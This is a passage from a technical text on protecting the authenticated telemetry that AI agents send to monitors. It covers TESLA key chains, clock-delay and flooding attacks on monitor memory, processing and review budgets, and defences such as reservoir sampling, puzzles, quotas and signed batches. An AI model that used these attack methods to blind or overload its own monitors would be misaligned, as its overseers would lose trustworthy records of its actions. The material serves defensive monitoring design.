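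Receivers usually get their time from the same satellite signals they need to authenticate. An attacker can record the genuine signal and replay it with a slowly growing delay. A receiver that sets its clock by this signal falls further behind until the attacker can forge data with keys that are already public. Anderson and colleagues therefore require a satellite-independent clock that the receiver sets through a two-way exchange. The European Union warns that time calculated from OSNMA's authenticated data is not itself authenticated, so using it doesn't solve the problem. TESLA-for-5G also depends on satellite time because it sets its clocks by GPS.

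*Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) examines attacks that manipulate a receiver's time. OSNMA checks that the data, tag and key belong together, and relies on its time requirement to exclude old keys. An attacker who controls the receiver's clock can therefore bypass the protocol without breaking its cryptography.

A monitor that set its clock by the timestamps in an agent's heartbeats would have the same weakness. An attacker could delay each heartbeat slightly more than the last, and the monitor's clock would fall behind even though every heartbeat carried a valid tag.

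## Floods that fill the monitor's memory

A monitor that uses TESLA has to store each message until the sender discloses its key, because it can't check the tag any earlier. An attacker without a key can therefore fill the monitor's memory with forged messages. If the sender is in interval 20, any message labeled with that interval passes the safety test, even if it has 16 random bytes in place of a tag, and it takes up as much memory as a genuine record. With a shared-key MAC or a signature, the monitor would check each message on arrival and discard the forgeries.

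When its memory is full, the monitor has to discard messages without verifying which are genuine. An attacker who can't block a record on the network may therefore still get rid of it by flooding the monitor at the right moment.

The attacker needs some way to insert messages. An outsider can't add anything to a TLS connection between the sender and the monitor, but a compromised relay can add messages to the stream it carries. If the monitor accepts packets without setting up a connection first, anyone who can reach it can flood it. Perrig and colleagues recommend checking, before the safety test, that a message has the right source address and port, doesn't repeat an earlier one, and isn't much larger than usual. An attacker can pass all three checks by forging the address and sending new messages of normal size.

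A flood can also spread through a sensor network if sensors pass messages on to their neighbours before they can check them. Ghasemzadeh, Payandeh and Aref (2017) simulated this in *A Hybrid DOS-Tolerant PKC-Based Key Management System for WSNs*, and the forged messages filled the sensors' memory and used up energy across the network. A telemetry collector that forwards unchecked messages would likewise pass a flood on to every monitor it serves.

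### How large the buffer has to be

A flood can't arrive faster than the monitor's network link allows. If the link delivers R bytes a second and each message waits at most D seconds for its key, the number of bytes waiting at any moment is at most

B = R × D.

A monitor with a buffer of this size never has to discard a message that might be genuine, however many computers the attacker has.

In 2001, Perrig and colleagues considered a receiver with a 10 Mbit/s connection and a disclosure delay of 500 ms. This connection delivers 1.25 MB a second, so the buffer has to hold 625 kB. They concluded that this buffer size should not be a major concern for the workstations of the time.

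If each monitor in the running example has a 100 Mbit/s link, it needs a 12.5 MB buffer to cover the one-second disclosure delay. Genuine telemetry takes up only about 20 kB of this. The longest wait is actually 1.25 seconds, because the clock bound adds 50 ms and the key can take 200 ms to arrive, so the buffer should hold 15.6 MB.

These figures apply if no forgery stays in memory longer than a genuine message. The safety test alone doesn't ensure this, because it rejects only messages that are too old. A forgery labelled with interval 172,800 would pass just after midnight and stay in memory all day. Perrig and colleagues have the receiver reject any message labelled with an interval the sender can't have reached yet. They introduced this check to prevent wasted computation, but it also removes such forgeries.

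The monitor should also allocate memory according to each message's actual size. If it reserves 1,000 bytes for every message, an attacker who sends 100-byte forgeries can fill memory ten times as fast as the link delivers data.

An attacker who can both flood the monitor and block the genuine keys can make every message wait longer. The flood then adds 12.5 MB of stored messages for each second without a key, or 750 MB in a minute. The monitor can't prevent this with a fixed buffer, but several seconds without a valid key are themselves a reason to raise an alarm.

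A monitor that serves 5,000 agents would need 62.5 GB if it reserved 12.5 MB for each one. It needs that much only if all 5,000 streams can reach 100 Mbit/s at once, which would take a 500 Gbit/s connection. If they all arrive over one 10 Gbit/s link, a shared buffer of 1.25 GB is enough for a one-second delay. With a smaller shared buffer, a flood sent under one agent's name could push out the records of all the others, so the monitor should limit how much memory each stream can use.

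Longer disclosure delays increase all these amounts. The six-second delay that allowed for a slow collector would require 75 MB at 100 Mbit/s, or 7.5 GB at 10 Gbit/s. *Cryptographic Security* describes the same trade-off for networks inside vehicles, where short delays make synchronisation difficult and longer ones require too much memory.

The simplest defence is to reserve enough memory for one link, which a server can usually do. This doesn't help if the flood fills the link itself, because the network will then drop genuine messages before they reach the monitor. That can happen with any protocol.

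### Choosing which messages to discard

Suppose a monitor has room for only 1,000 messages, or about 1 MB, and receives 10,000 messages for one interval before that interval's key arrives. The monitor will lose at least 9,000 of them, but its discard policy affects whether the attacker can choose which ones.

The simplest policy is to keep the first 1,000 messages and refuse the rest. Perrig and colleagues consider this a poor choice because an attacker can send all the forgeries at the start of the interval. They suggest that each new message should replace a randomly chosen one when the buffer is full. The newest message then always gets in, but one of the first 1,000 has to survive 9,000 replacements. Its chance of doing so is

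(1 − 1/1,000)^9,000 ≈ 0.0001.

An attacker can therefore wait for the genuine record to arrive and then send the flood.

Reservoir sampling removes this advantage by giving every message the same chance of being kept. Liu and Ning, in *Efficient Distribution of Key Chain Commitments for Broadcast Authentication*, use it for the messages that deliver new commitments. A receiver with room for m messages stores the first m. After that, it keeps the k-th message to arrive overall with probability m/k, replacing a randomly chosen stored message.

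To see why the chances are equal, consider a message that the receiver has already stored. When the j-th message arrives, the receiver keeps it with probability m/j, and it replaces the stored message in one out of m such cases. The stored message is therefore lost with probability 1/j and survives with probability (j − 1)/j. For the k-th of n messages, the overall chance of being in the buffer at the end is

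(m/k) × (k/(k + 1)) × ((k + 1)/(k + 2)) × … × ((n − 1)/n) = m/n.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the arrival position k makes no difference. With 1,000 places and 10,000 arrivals, the policies compare as follows:

| Position of the genuine message | Keep the first 1,000 | Replace a random message at every arrival | Reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 5,000th | 0 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
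| 9,000th | 0 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| 10,000th | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

With reservoir sampling, the attacker can reduce a message's chance of being kept only by sending more forgeries. The loss is still severe, since the monitor can expect to keep only one of the ten genuine messages from an interval. Giving priority to alarms wouldn't help, because the attacker could label every forgery as an alarm.

### Floods aimed at commitment messages

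Losing nine in ten records would ruin a log, but losing nine in ten messages does much less harm when the sender repeats the same message many times. Liu and Ning's multi-level key chains rely on this repetition, because a sensor needs only one genuine copy of each commitment message.

If a fraction p of the copies are forged and a sensor keeps m of them at random, all m are forged with probability of about p^m. Liu and Ning therefore estimate the chance of keeping at least one genuine copy as

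1 − p^m.

When 95 per cent of copies are forged, one place gives a 5 per cent chance of success, ten places give 40 per cent, and 39 places give 86 per cent. The sender should transmit its copies at random times, because an attacker who knows the schedule can jam the radio channel at those moments.

Liu and Ning tested the method on a simulated 10-kilobit-per-second radio channel. The sender broadcast 20 commitment messages and 100 data messages a minute. Each sensor had 512 bytes of memory, enough for three data messages and 39 copies of a commitment message. With 95 per cent of the commitment messages forged, sensors still authenticated over 95 per cent of the data messages they received, but performance fell sharply when the forged share rose further.

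This is better than the 86 per cent that the formula gives, probably because a sensor has two chances to get each commitment. The commitment is in one message and its hash is in the message before, so a sensor usually needs a genuine copy of only one of them. Forgeries even helped when the channel lost 90 per cent of messages, because they contained genuine published keys that the sensors had missed.

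Repetition uses a lot of bandwidth. Ruan and Hori, in *DoS attack-tolerant TESLA-based broadcast authentication protocol in Internet of Things*, calculate how much a sender needs if the attacker uses all the remaining capacity. If data messages take up a fraction B_d of the channel and the target probability is P, genuine commitment messages need at least

B_a = (1 − B_d)(1 − (1 − P)^(1/m)).

On a channel with no other data, the sender needs 90 per cent of the capacity for a 90 per cent chance of success if receivers have one place, 21 per cent if they have ten, and 4.5 per cent if they have 50.

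The formula 1 − p^m doesn't apply to log records that the sender transmits only once. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive, of which 500 are different genuine records and the rest are forged, and the monitor keeps 1,000. The forged share is 95 per cent, so the formula gives 1 − 0.95^1,000, which is almost exactly 1, but this is only the chance that the monitor keeps at least one genuine record. Each genuine record has a one in ten chance of being kept, so the monitor loses about 450 of the 500.

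The sender would have to transmit about 22 copies of a record to give it a 90 per cent chance under these conditions. It could do this for a few alarms, but repeating everything would raise the running example's telemetry from about 0.17 to 3.6 Mbit/s. Commitment messages are less of a problem for agent telemetry because monitors can check a signed commitment on arrival and don't have to store forgeries.

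### Checking the published key first

Each TESLA message also contains an older key, which the monitor can check before it stores anything. A message from interval 20 must contain K_18, and an attacker can't invent a K_18 that leads back to the commitment. Perrig and colleagues call this a weak form of immediate authentication. It adds no data to the standard message format, but it requires a key in every message, so the sender can't publish each key only once, which would have saved about 25 megabytes a day in the running example.

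The check stops only attackers who can't read the telemetry, because anyone who can read it can copy K_18 from a genuine message and put it in thousands of forgeries. Perrig and colleagues estimate that each copied key is useful for only one interval. It can be useful for longer if the monitor also accepts late messages, up to about a second in the running example. An attacker with continuous access to the stream can copy a new key every half second.

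### Using each key once

If the sender uses each MAC key for only one message, every genuine message publishes a key that no earlier message contained. The monitor can then refuse to store any message whose published key it has already received. Copied keys become useless as soon as the genuine message arrives, and the buffer grows by at most one message for each key the sender publishes.

For the running example, Perrig and colleagues would set the interval to the 50 ms gap between messages, which requires a disclosure delay of nine intervals. The monitor would need room for about a dozen messages, or 13 kB, however large the flood. Each day would require ten times as many keys, and both sides would compute the two one-way functions for every message instead of once per interval, which a server can easily do 20 times a second.

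But agents don't produce records at a steady rate. Perrig and colleagues let a sender use keys from future intervals during a short burst, as long as no key becomes public too soon after the message it protects. The sender skips one key for each interval in which it sends nothing. For longer bursts, the sender could combine all the records from the same 50 ms into one message.

An attacker can still defeat this defence by copying the published key from a genuine message in transit and delivering a forgery with that key to the monitor first. The monitor stores the forgery and then discards the genuine message as a repeat. When the key needed to check the forgery's tag arrives, the monitor finds that the tag is wrong and rejects the forgery, but it has already lost the genuine message.

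Perrig and colleagues argue that overtaking messages is difficult without control of some part of the network, and an attacker with that control could drop messages anyway. Networks sometimes deliver messages out of order, which occasionally gives other attackers an opportunity. The monitor can treat these cases as additional losses. For telemetry, overtaking may be easier to notice than a dropped message, because it leaves a forgery with a valid published key and a wrong tag.

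### Storing tags instead of messages

TESLA++, a version of TESLA for communication between vehicles, reduces the amount that a receiver has to store by changing the order of transmission. As Ruan and Hori describe it, the protocol has four steps:

1. The sender transmits only the tag and the interval number, and keeps the message.
2. The receiver applies the safety test. If the tag is safe, the receiver computes a shorter MAC of the tag with a secret key of its own and stores the result.
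3. After the disclosure delay, the sender transmits the message and its key.
4. The receiver checks the key, recomputes the tag and its shorter MAC, and looks for a match among the stored values.

An attacker who waits for the key can tag a false message correctly, but the receiver has no stored value for it. The genuine message itself can therefore arrive at any time.

Ruan and Hori consider a 56 Mbit/s channel, an interval of 100 ms and 10-byte tags. An attacker could send about 70,000 tags in one interval, and the receiver would store 3 bytes for each. There are about 16.8 million possible 3-byte values, so with 70,000 of them in memory, one false message in 240 would match by chance. An attacker could wait for the key and then send a few hundred false messages until one was accepted. Ruan and Hori consider the chance of a false match negligible, which is reasonable if the receiver has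 stored only a few values, but not during a flood.

A telemetry monitor can avoid this by storing the whole 16-byte tag. Each entry then takes 20 bytes, including the 4-byte interval number, instead of more than 1,000, so the same memory holds about 50 times as many genuine entries. The reduction in memory is smaller under attack, because an attacker can send forged tags in very small packets. With ordinary internet headers, each packet is 48 bytes, and a 100 Mbit/s link can carry about 260,000 of them a second. Storing the entries from one second of this traffic takes 5.2 MB, compared with 12.5 MB for standard TESLA.

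A flood can still push out genuine tags if the buffer is too small, and the monitor can't accept a message without its tag. Ruan and Hori combine early tags with random selection for this reason. The monitor also needs two transmissions to arrive for each record, so if the network loses 2 per cent of packets, the monitor will lose about 4 per cent of records.

The delay is a more serious drawback for live monitoring. When an agent sends an alarm, the monitor at first receives only a tag, which doesn't reveal the alarm's contents. The monitor therefore can't pause the agent provisionally, as it could with standard TESLA. If an attacker stops the sender before it transmits the message, the monitor has proof only that some message existed.

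*A Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication Protocol for IoV Cybersecurity* mentions a later design for vehicles that reduces memory use with a cuckoo filter, a compact table of short fingerprints. Short fingerprints can match by chance, so the table size and fingerprint length must be chosen to handle a flood.

### Holding messages at the sender

In Perrig and colleagues' method for immediate verification, message 21 contains the hash of message 41, so the sender has to store messages for the length of the disclosure delay. The monitor never buffers forged messages that don't match the hash, and an outsider can't fill the sender's memory because only the sender puts messages there.

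The sender has to store only 20 messages, or 20 kB, but each message must carry a 32-byte hash as well as the usual 36 bytes of TESLA data, for a total of 68 bytes. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, and the monitor can verify it immediately, without delay at the sender. The hash method is therefore useful mainly where signatures take too much computation.

The method also depends on regular, reliable delivery. If each message has room for only one hash, the sending rate must stay constant. If message 21 is lost, the monitor has to store message 41 and wait for its key, as in standard TESLA. Perrig and colleagues suggest including the hashes of several later messages to allow for losses and changing rates, but each extra hash adds 32 bytes.

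A more basic weakness is that the early hash covers only part of the later message. Message 41 contains a record and a hash for message 61, but the hash in message 21 covers only the record. An attacker can copy message 41 and send thousands of versions that differ only in the hash for message 61. All of them pass the immediate check, so the monitor has to store the competing hashes and their tags until the key for message 41 arrives.

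Ning, Liu and Du raise this objection in *Mitigating DoS Attacks against Signature-Based Broadcast Authentication in Wireless Sensor Networks*. They worried that sensors would pass such forgeries across the network and exhaust their batteries. A monitor needs only 48 bytes for each competing hash and tag, because it can store the record once. But if it runs out of space and discards the genuine hash, it will have to store message 61 until its key arrives. The attacker can then use an ordinary flood to push message 61 out of memory.

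Extending the hash to cover the whole of message 41 would solve the problem only if the sender had the later messages in advance. The hash in message 21 would depend on the hash in message 41, which would depend on the one in message 61, and so on to the end of the stream. A broadcaster could compute all these hashes for a finished film, but an agent's sender can't compute them for actions the agent hasn't taken yet.

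Liu and Ning's commitment messages have the same weakness, and the attacker in their tests exploited it. Each message contains the next commitment and the hash of the one after that. Sensors could check the commitment immediately, but not the hash. To save memory, they stored the first copy in full (40 bytes) and only the 8-byte hash from every other copy, so 39 copies fitted into very little space. This method assumes that the attacker changes the hash but not the tag, although sensors can't check the tag immediately either. If the tags also differed, a sensor would have to store 16 bytes for each additional copy and could keep only about 20 copies. The formula's estimate would then fall from 86 to 64 per cent.

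The sender doesn't have to hold back messages that it can predict. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues use early hashes in a system whose base station sets the keys and timing of every cycle, so the base station already knows the next message when it sends the current one. Most agent telemetry isn't predictable, but a sender could prepare its heartbeats in advance. Each heartbeat would need a secret random number, since otherwise an attacker who stopped the sender could guess the next heartbeat and transmit it.

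## Floods that use up the monitor's processing time

A monitor with enough memory for every message can still run out of processing time. An attacker can make it check long stretches of the key chain, check false signatures, or pass forged records to a language model or a person for analysis that takes much more work.

### False interval numbers

A TESLA monitor checks a published key by applying F repeatedly until it reaches the last key it accepted. The number of steps depends on the message's interval number, which any sender can set. Just after midnight, an attacker can send a message labelled with interval 172,802 and put 16 random bytes where K_172,800 belongs. The monitor then applies F about 172,800 times before it rejects the key.

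Suppose one processor core can apply F 5 million times a second, about twice the speed estimated earlier for a 1.6 GHz processor. Each of these messages then takes 35 ms to check, so 29 of them a second occupy the core completely. At 200 bytes each, they add up to 46 kbit/s, less than a third of the genuine traffic in the running example. If the monitor doesn't compare the interval number with the length of the chain, the attacker can send any 4-byte number, up to 4.3 billion, and a single message could take 14 minutes to check.

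Smaller devices are easier to overwhelm. *DoS-resilient Cooperative Beacon Verification for Vehicular Communication Systems* (Jin and Papadimitratos, 2019) estimates that a car's computer can calculate 864,000 hashes "within a few seconds", which is enough for only five checks of a 172,800-key chain.

TESLA's safety test, x < i + d, doesn't stop this attack, because a higher interval number i makes it easier to pass. The future-interval test of Perrig and colleagues, which also keeps some forgeries out of memory, limits the damage by requiring that i be no later than x, the latest interval the sender can have reached:

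i ≤ x.

The attacker can now make the monitor check at most as many steps as there are keys it could actually have missed, which is one or two if the monitor is up to date.

### Limiting the length of a chain check

The future-interval test gives less protection after an outage. If the monitor loses its connection for an hour, it misses 7,200 keys, and each false key can then take 7,200 steps, or 1.4 ms, to check. Checks stay this slow until the first genuine key arrives, normally within a fraction of a second. Even if it arrives within 50 ms, a 100 Mbit/s flood of 200-byte messages can put about 3,100 forgeries ahead of it, and checking them takes 4.5 seconds. An attacker who also blocks the genuine messages can keep the checks slow for longer.

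The 2005 description of TESLA by Perrig and colleagues includes a limit, g, on how many steps the monitor will check. If v is the number of the last key it accepted, a message from interval i must satisfy

i − d − v ≤ g.

The monitor starts with g at 16. Whenever a message fails this test or contains a false key, g drops to 1. Each new key that the monitor verifies raises g by 1, up to 16. During a continuous flood, a false key therefore requires one step on average.

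An attacker can try to make the monitor do more work by waiting for g to recover. Perrig and colleagues calculate that this forces 16 steps for every 15 genuine packets. An attacker who attacks after every new key can force slightly more work, at two steps per key, which is still trivial.

The limit causes a more serious problem for honest traffic. After an hour's outage, the next genuine key is 7,200 steps ahead, so the monitor rejects it and lowers g to 1. Every later key is even further ahead, and g can rise only after a successful check, so under the rule as written the monitor rejects every remaining key in the chain. An outage of about eight seconds is enough to cause this when g is 16. When g is 1, missing every copy of a single key is enough, so an attacker could send one false key to lower g and then block the connection for a second.

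Perrig and colleagues suggest treating large gaps as losses, but the monitor still needs a way to rejoin the stream. It can repeat the signed exchange from its initial set-up to get a recently published key as its new starting point. It can also work back from that key to the last one it accepted before the outage, a one-time computation of 7,200 steps that lets it check any messages it had stored.

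If verifying a signature takes 50 microseconds, it takes as long as 250 steps along the chain. For gaps of more than about two minutes, checking a signed key is therefore faster than following the chain, even when nobody is attacking. If the monitor can't send requests, the sender could broadcast a signed key every minute, which would add about 120 kilobytes a day with Ed25519.

### False signatures

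An attacker can make a false signature from 64 random bytes, but the monitor has to do a full verification to reject it. In 2001, Perrig and colleagues warned that schemes which spread one signature over several packets were vulnerable to floods of packets falsely marked as containing it.

With the same assumption of 50 microseconds per check, one core can verify 20,000 signatures a second. The genuine telemetry in the running example uses 0.1 per cent of that capacity. These are the cores a monitor would need during a flood of 200-byte messages, using the earlier estimate of SHA-256's speed for the MAC:

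| Flood | Messages per second | Cores to check signatures | Cores to check MACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 62,500 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| 10 Gbit/s | 6,250,000 | 313 | 3.5 |

A server could handle the smaller flood, but few operators would reserve 300 cores for the larger one. If the monitor has one core for signatures and checks messages in order of arrival, the 100 Mbit/s flood makes its queue grow by 42,500 messages a second. An alarm that arrives ten seconds into the attack waits 21 seconds to be checked.

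The sender can face a similar attack if it answers time requests itself, because it has to sign each reply. The hash tree described earlier limits the sender to one signature per batch of requests, or 20 a second if each batch covers 50 ms. Perrig and colleagues note that the attack is impossible if the sender and its receivers use a time server instead.

### A defence for vehicle messages

Cars that exchange signed messages by radio are especially vulnerable to signature floods. In *Accountable, Scalable and DoS-resilient Secure Vehicular Communication*, Jin and Papadimitratos (2025) consider cars that broadcast their position and speed ten times a second. If a signature takes 4 ms to verify, a car can check 250 messages a second, enough for 25 neighbours. The radio channel can carry about 2,000 messages a second, so a single attacker can send about eight times as many as the car can check.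 The attacker also changes address with every message, so limiting the number of messages per address doesn't stop the flood.

The proposed design keeps the signatures and adds a key chain for selecting which ones the car checks. Each message contains a new key from the sender's chain. Verifying one signature from a neighbour gives the car the starting point of that neighbour's chain. The car then queues only the first message with the correct key for each 100 ms slot and drops the rest. An attacker can copy a key only after hearing it, and by then the genuine message has normally arrived.

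The cars also save work by verifying several messages with one signature. Each message includes the hashes of the sender's three previous messages, so a valid signature on the newest one also verifies those three. A message can also include hashes of messages from other cars that the sender has checked. These hashes help the receiving car find genuine new neighbours among the forgeries, although the car still verifies a signature before trusting a new neighbour's chain.

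Each car divides its processing time equally between known and unknown senders, so a flood of messages under invented names can't use up all of it. The car generally checks the newest messages first (last-come-first-served), with some randomness so that nearby cars don't all check the same message.

Jin and Papadimitratos simulated two minutes of midday traffic in Cologne, with 16 attacking transmitters in a grid in the busiest part of the city. Each sent 250 to 1,000 forged messages a second, depending on the test, and signature checks took 0.4 to 4 ms. Messages expired after one second.

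They report an average delay of 50 ms, with less than 1 per cent of genuine messages expiring under attack, compared with 50 to nearly 100 per cent under first-come-first-served checking. In their main attack test, about 60 per cent expired under first-come-first-served checking. The highest losses seem to come from a flood of false hazard warnings, which cars check before position messages.

When the simulated cars checked the newest messages first but had none of the other defences, they waited much less time for each verified message but still lost about 60 per cent of messages. The order of the queue doesn't affect how many signatures a car can check, so the reduction in losses has to come from filtering out forgeries and verifying several messages at once.

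The new design's advantage shrinks with faster hardware. When a check took 0.4 ms and each attacker sent 1,000 messages a second, the standard method lost about 10 per cent of messages overall and 20 per cent in overloaded cars, while the new design lost almost none. Jin and Papadimitratos found that the standard method worked better in light traffic without an attack.

The new design had mixed results for hazard warnings. A car first sends a warning's hash in an ordinary message, and receivers drop any warning whose hash they haven't seen. With this design, receivers verified about 80 per cent of genuine warnings, after an average wait of 0.17 seconds. The standard method verified about half when attackers sent only false warnings, with an average wait of 1.6 seconds. But it verified about 90 per cent, after 0.6 seconds, when they split the flood between warnings and position messages. The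 new design was faster in that case but lost more warnings, probably because some receivers missed the hash.

Sharing results also lets dishonest cars vouch for forged messages. Without safeguards, one such car could make another accept more than 100 forgeries. Rechecking a random 20 per cent of signatures reduced the number to around 20, and comparing the claims of different cars reduced it to a few.

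A telemetry monitor has an easier task because its senders are usually known in advance and it can get their commitments before an attack starts. The key-chain filter is the most useful part of the design here. The filter works less well over a network with several routes, where an attacker might deliver a forgery with a copied key before the genuine message arrives.

Checking the newest messages first also works better for position reports than for logs. A car's position from two seconds ago has little value, while a record of a deleted file may matter for months. During a flood, the monitor can check new messages first and store the rest to check later, since their signatures remain valid. After a minute of the 100 Mbit/s flood, a monitor using one core to check signatures would have about 2.6 million unchecked messages, which would take up 510 megabytes and need another two minutes to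 check.

### Forgeries that reach a model or a person

Forged records cost far more when a language model or a person reads them than they do during authentication.

The estimates below are for 200-byte forgeries. They assume that a processor core costs $0.05 an hour, the model costs $1 per million tokens (pieces of text about four bytes long), and a reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends two minutes on each alarm. Actual prices vary widely, but the rows differ so much that their order would almost certainly stay the same.

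| Step | Work per forgery | Cost of a million forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Check a MAC | 0.6 µs | $0.000008 |
| Verify a signature | 50 µs | $0.0007 |
| Read with a language model | 50 tokens | $50 |
| Review by a person | 2 minutes | $2,000,000 |

At these prices, an hour of the 100 Mbit/s flood would cost about $11,000 if the model read everything. The bill would be much higher if the model reread earlier records to understand each new one. With 20,000 tokens of context and no discount for repeated text, each forged record would cost 2 cents to read.

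A small flood is enough to attack the model's budget. The running example has about 432 million tokens of genuine telemetry a day, which would cost $432 to read. Twenty forged 1,000-byte records a second would double that cost while using only 160 kbit/s of bandwidth. A human reviewer is even easier to overload, since one forged alarm every two minutes takes up all of their time. A limit on network traffic would not detect such an attack.

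The monitor should therefore run cheap checks first. Suppose test A costs c_A and rejects a fraction r_A of forgeries, while test B costs c_B and rejects a fraction r_B. If each test rejects the same fraction whether or not the other has already run, the average cost per forgery is

- A first: c_A + (1 − r_A)c_B
- B first: c_B + (1 − r_B)c_A

Running check A before check B takes less time on average if c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B, where c is the time a check takes and r is the fraction of forgeries it rejects. For example, putting a 0.6-microsecond filter that catches 90 per cent of forgeries before a 50-microsecond signature check reduces the average processing time per forgery from 50 to 5.6 microseconds. The filter would be useless after the signature check, which rejects all forgeries.

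With TESLA, the language model should normally wait until the monitor has checked the tag. If an alarm needs a faster response, a simple program can detect it and provisionally pause the agent.

Authentication can't reduce the time the monitor spends processing genuine records. If an agent reads a web page that an attacker controls, the page could lead it to make thousands of pointless tool calls. The sender would record and authenticate them all correctly, and the monitor's model would have to read them.

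### Group MACs

A group MAC lets every monitor quickly reject outsiders' messages. The sender shares one key with all its monitors and adds a tag that covers the whole message, including the TESLA data. Each monitor checks this tag on arrival and stores the message only if the tag is correct. It can also check the tag before verifying a signature, so outsiders can't force it to do slow signature verifications.

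In the running example, a 16-byte group tag adds 28 megabytes a day and takes the sender about 1.5 microseconds per message. An outsider can still replay a genuine message with its valid tag, so the monitor also has to reject repeated sequence numbers.

Anyone with the group key can defeat this filter. Perrig and colleagues say it makes sense only where receivers trust one another not to flood the group but think one of them might impersonate the sender. Three established organisations might meet that condition, but an intruder who copied the key from one of them could flood all three.

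A separate key for each monitor would limit the damage from a stolen key. But if the sender can attach a separate tag for each monitor, those tags already authenticate its messages, and it doesn't need TESLA. If it also needs to prove the messages' origin to a third party, it might sign them and use the tags to filter out forgeries before the monitor checks signatures.

### Message-specific puzzles

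A puzzle makes each message expensive to produce but cheap to check. Ning and colleagues proposed message-specific puzzles to protect sensors from signature floods. Before sending message i, the sender searches for a number P such that

hash(i, message, signature, K_i, P)

starts with a chosen number of zero bits. The puzzle key K_i comes from a one-way key chain, and the sender publishes it together with the message. A receiver checks that K_i belongs to the chain and that the hash has enough zeros, and only then verifies the signature. The attacker doesn't know K_i in advance, so can't solve puzzles for forgeries before the genuine message appears.

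If the hash must start with 16 zero bits, finding P takes 65,536 attempts on average. At 5 million hashes a second, the sender needs 13 ms per message, or about a quarter of one core for 20 messages a second. An attacker with the same type of processor would need about 260 cores to produce the 20,000 valid solutions a second that would occupy one of the monitor's cores.

But an attacker with a graphics card that computes 5 billion hashes a second could solve 76,000 of these puzzles a second, enough to occupy almost four of the monitor's cores. Raising the requirement to 20 zeros would reduce that to about a quarter of a core, but a legitimate sender would then need an average of 0.2 seconds per message and more than four cores to keep up. Search times also vary randomly, so about one message in 20 would take longer than 0.6 seconds, and an alarm could be among those delayed.

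Puzzles therefore suit a powerful sender that broadcasts rarely to weak receivers, the situation Ning and colleagues had in mind. Jin and Papadimitratos consider earlier puzzle schemes unsuitable for frequent messages between cars. A telemetry sender could still use a hard puzzle for the next day's signed commitment, because it can prepare that message hours in advance. With 28 zeros, finding a solution would take the sender about a minute, and the same graphics card could produce only about 19 forgeries with valid solutions a second.

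### Quotas for each sender

A quota limits how much work the monitor does for one sender. The quota for the sender in the running example might be 100 messages a second, five times the normal rate. A flood under that sender's name then can't use up the processing time reserved for other agents.

The monitor has to identify the sender before it counts a message against that sender's quota. Suppose it relies on the name in the message, and an attacker sends 62,500 forgeries a second under one sender's name. If the monitor picks 100 of the messages under that name at random each second, it will process one genuine record about every 31 seconds. The quota keeps the flood from using up the processing time for other senders, but most of the targeted sender's genuine records go unprocessed.

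A better rule is to count only messages that have passed a quick authentication check, such as a MAC, and give all unidentified messages a fixed share of processing time. The equal division between known and unknown cars works this way. New senders may wait a long time during a flood, but known senders keep their share.

Quotas can also delay an honest sender's records when those records matter most. For example, an agent that starts deleting files may produce 500 records a second. The sender could save unused allowance for such bursts, and the monitor should store any excess for later analysis instead of discarding it. An unusually high rate of authentic messages is also a reason to examine the agent.

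A compromised sender with a valid key can use its whole quota, but the monitor can trace the messages to it. Jin and Papadimitratos leave floods of correctly signed messages out of their attacker model because the authorities can identify the car that sent them and revoke its credentials. When alarms go to human reviewers, the monitor could group similar ones from the same sender, so that a reviewer sees one case instead of 500.

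### A saturated network link

No authentication scheme can relieve a saturated network link, because a message has already used the link by the time the monitor can check it. If an attacker sends 1 Gbit/s to a monitor with a 100 Mbit/s connection, the network has to drop about 90 per cent of the traffic. If it drops messages at random, it loses about 90 per cent of the genuine records too, however quickly the monitor can verify them.

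The operator has to deal with this attack before the traffic reaches the narrow link. A network provider can filter traffic by address or rate, or the operator can use a private connection that outsiders can't reach. A program at the provider's end could check group MACs and forward only valid messages, but an attacker could still fill the link to that program. A second route to the monitor is useful for alarms, and the sender should keep a local copy of its records until the flood ends.

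| Resource | Defence | Cost to honest users | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A buffer large enough for the whole link | 12.5 MB for each second of delay at 100 Mbit/s | A flood combined with blocked keys |
| Processing time for chain checks | Future-interval test | Almost none | False keys sent after an outage |
| Processing time for chain checks | Limit g | Possible lockout after missed keys | An attacker who causes a short outage |
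| Processing time for chain checks | Freshly signed key after an outage | One request and one signature | A flood of false replies |
| Processing time for signatures | Key-chain filter | 16 bytes per message | A copied key that arrives before the genuine message |
| Processing time for signatures | Group MAC | 16 bytes per message | Anyone with the group key |
| Processing time for signatures | Puzzle with 16 zeros | 13 ms of computing per message | An attacker with graphics cards |
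| Model budget and reviewers' time | Authentication before analysis | About a second of delay with TESLA | A compromised sender, or an agent that an attacker has manipulated |
| Processing time, model budget and reviewers' time | Quota for each authenticated sender | Delays during bursts | Many compromised senders together |
| Network link | Filtering by the provider, or a private connection | Extra infrastructure | A flood that fills the provider's own links |

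## Signed batches and linked logs

Delayed disclosure can convince a monitor that a message is genuine, but proving this to an outsider requires a signature. Signing every message in the running example with ML-DSA-44 would add 4.2 gigabytes a day. The sender can sign far less often by signing a hash that depends on many messages, because nobody can feasibly change one of those messages without changing the hash.

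### One signature for many messages

*How to Sign Digital Streams* (Gennaro and Rohatgi, 1997) describes a scheme in which each message contains the hash of the next, so the sender has to sign only the first. The receiver checks that signature, then checks each later message on arrival against the hash in the message before it. With SHA-256, this adds 32 bytes per message. But if a message is lost, the receiver can't verify the ones after it. The sender also has to compute the hashes from the last message backward, so the scheme can't be used for live telemetry.

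For live streams, Gennaro and Rohatgi used one-time signatures. Each message contains a new public key, and the sender signs the message with the private key that matches the public key in the previous one. One-time signatures need only fast hash computations, but they are long. A Winternitz signature with SHA-256, a common modern design, takes 2,144 bytes, almost as much as an ML-DSA-44 signature.

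*Digital Signatures for Flows and Multicasts* (Wong and Lam, 1998) uses a hash tree instead. For a batch of 16 messages, the sender computes the hashes h_1 to h_16, then hashes them in pairs to get eight values, then four, two and finally one. The sender signs this last value, the root.

Each message carries the four hashes that the monitor needs to get from that message to the root. For message 5, the monitor:

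1. hashes the message to get h_5, and combines it with h_6;
2. combines the result with the hash covering messages 7 and 8;
3. combines that with the hash covering messages 1 to 4;
4. combines that with the hash covering messages 9 to 16, which gives the root.

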